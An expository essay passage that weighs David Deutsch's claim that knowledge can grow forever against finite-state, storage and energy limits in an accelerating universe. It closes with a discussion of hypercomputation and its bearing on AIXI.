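The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that knowledge can grow without limit. His premise is that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. He reasons that if some change were impossible no matter what people knew, that fact would itself be a law of nature.

He then argues that people can in principle understand anything that any mind could. Ordinary computers can all run the same programs and differ only in speed and memory, and he thinks something similar is true of minds that create explanations. A superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but humans with enough time and help could understand any explanation. Finally, he holds that all knowledge contains errors and that each solution leads to new and better problems. There will therefore always be more problems to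 solve, and however much people learn, they will still be near the beginning.

This is an argument that no particular piece of knowledge is out of reach, but it doesn't follow that a physical mind could accumulate knowledge forever. If a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, has finitely many possible states and each state determines the next, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. A three-bit counter, for example, goes from 0 to 7 and starts again. A larger computer takes longer, but it must also eventually stop or repeat. Random changes might prevent an exact loop, but they would not add any states.

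With a cosmological constant, everything a civilization could ever use may have only a finite number of states. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* cites a result by the physicist Raphael Bousso that no single experiment could access more than about 10¹²² bits. A memory of that size has 2 to the power of 10¹²² states, vastly more than the number of steps Krauss and Starkman's energy limit allows. A civilization that erased bits would therefore run out of energy long before it ran out of new states.

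Deutsch could reply that knowledge grows by improving, and that a better theory may take up less space than a worse one, as Newton's laws are shorter than a table of planetary positions. But a memory of *n* bits can have only 2ⁿ different contents. If each were better than the last, none could recur, so the improvements would have to end after at most 2ⁿ steps. There might still be infinitely many truths left to discover. Dyson compared the physical world to mathematics, in which Gödel's theorem always leaves some questions open. A memory of fixed size would still not have room for all the answers.

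To escape this conclusion, the system must keep gaining states, which requires more matter, more energy or more room. Deutsch recognizes that his view depends on cosmology. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he endorsed a version of Tipler's Omega Point. By 2011 he accepted that the accelerating expansion was evidence against it, and suggested that a distant civilization might harness dark energy instead. The civilization would have to gather that energy over ever larger distances, so its thinking would slow down much as in Dyson's scheme. Krauss and Starkman had already argued that nobody can extract useful work from a cosmological constant while it remains constant. Deutsch's dark energy proposal therefore requires dark energy to be something other than a cosmological constant, which the measurements allow but do not establish.

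### Why hypercomputation would change the answer

Hypercomputation means computing something that no ordinary computer could, even with unlimited time and memory. One imaginary example is a machine that takes half a second for its first step, then halves the time for each step after that, so it completes infinitely many steps in one second. This machine could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. It would run the program and turn on a light if the program stopped. If the light was still off after one second, the program would never stop.

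Tipler's Omega Point would also perform infinitely many steps in a finite time, but it would not be a machine of this kind. Its steps would fill all the time there is, so there would be no time afterwards for anyone to look at the light.

Another proposal uses quantities that vary continuously. Dyson cites a theorem by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, which shows that waves obeying a simple equation can converge so that their strength at one point is a number no digital computer can calculate. An ideal analog device could measure that number. A device that stored and used numbers with infinitely many digits would have infinitely many states, so the argument about repetition would not apply to it. But noise limits every real measurement to finitely many digits, and a digital computer can print any finite string of digits. No known physical process performs hypercomputation, and the limits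 on energy and storage suggest that none can.

If hypercomputers existed, a powerful enough one could reach the theoretical maximum of intelligence by running AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. However, that score covers only worlds that an ordinary computer could simulate, and a world containing a hypercomputer might not be one of them. Turing's argument would also apply to hypercomputers. A machine that could tell whether any ordinary program stops could not always tell whether programs for machines as powerful as itself stop.
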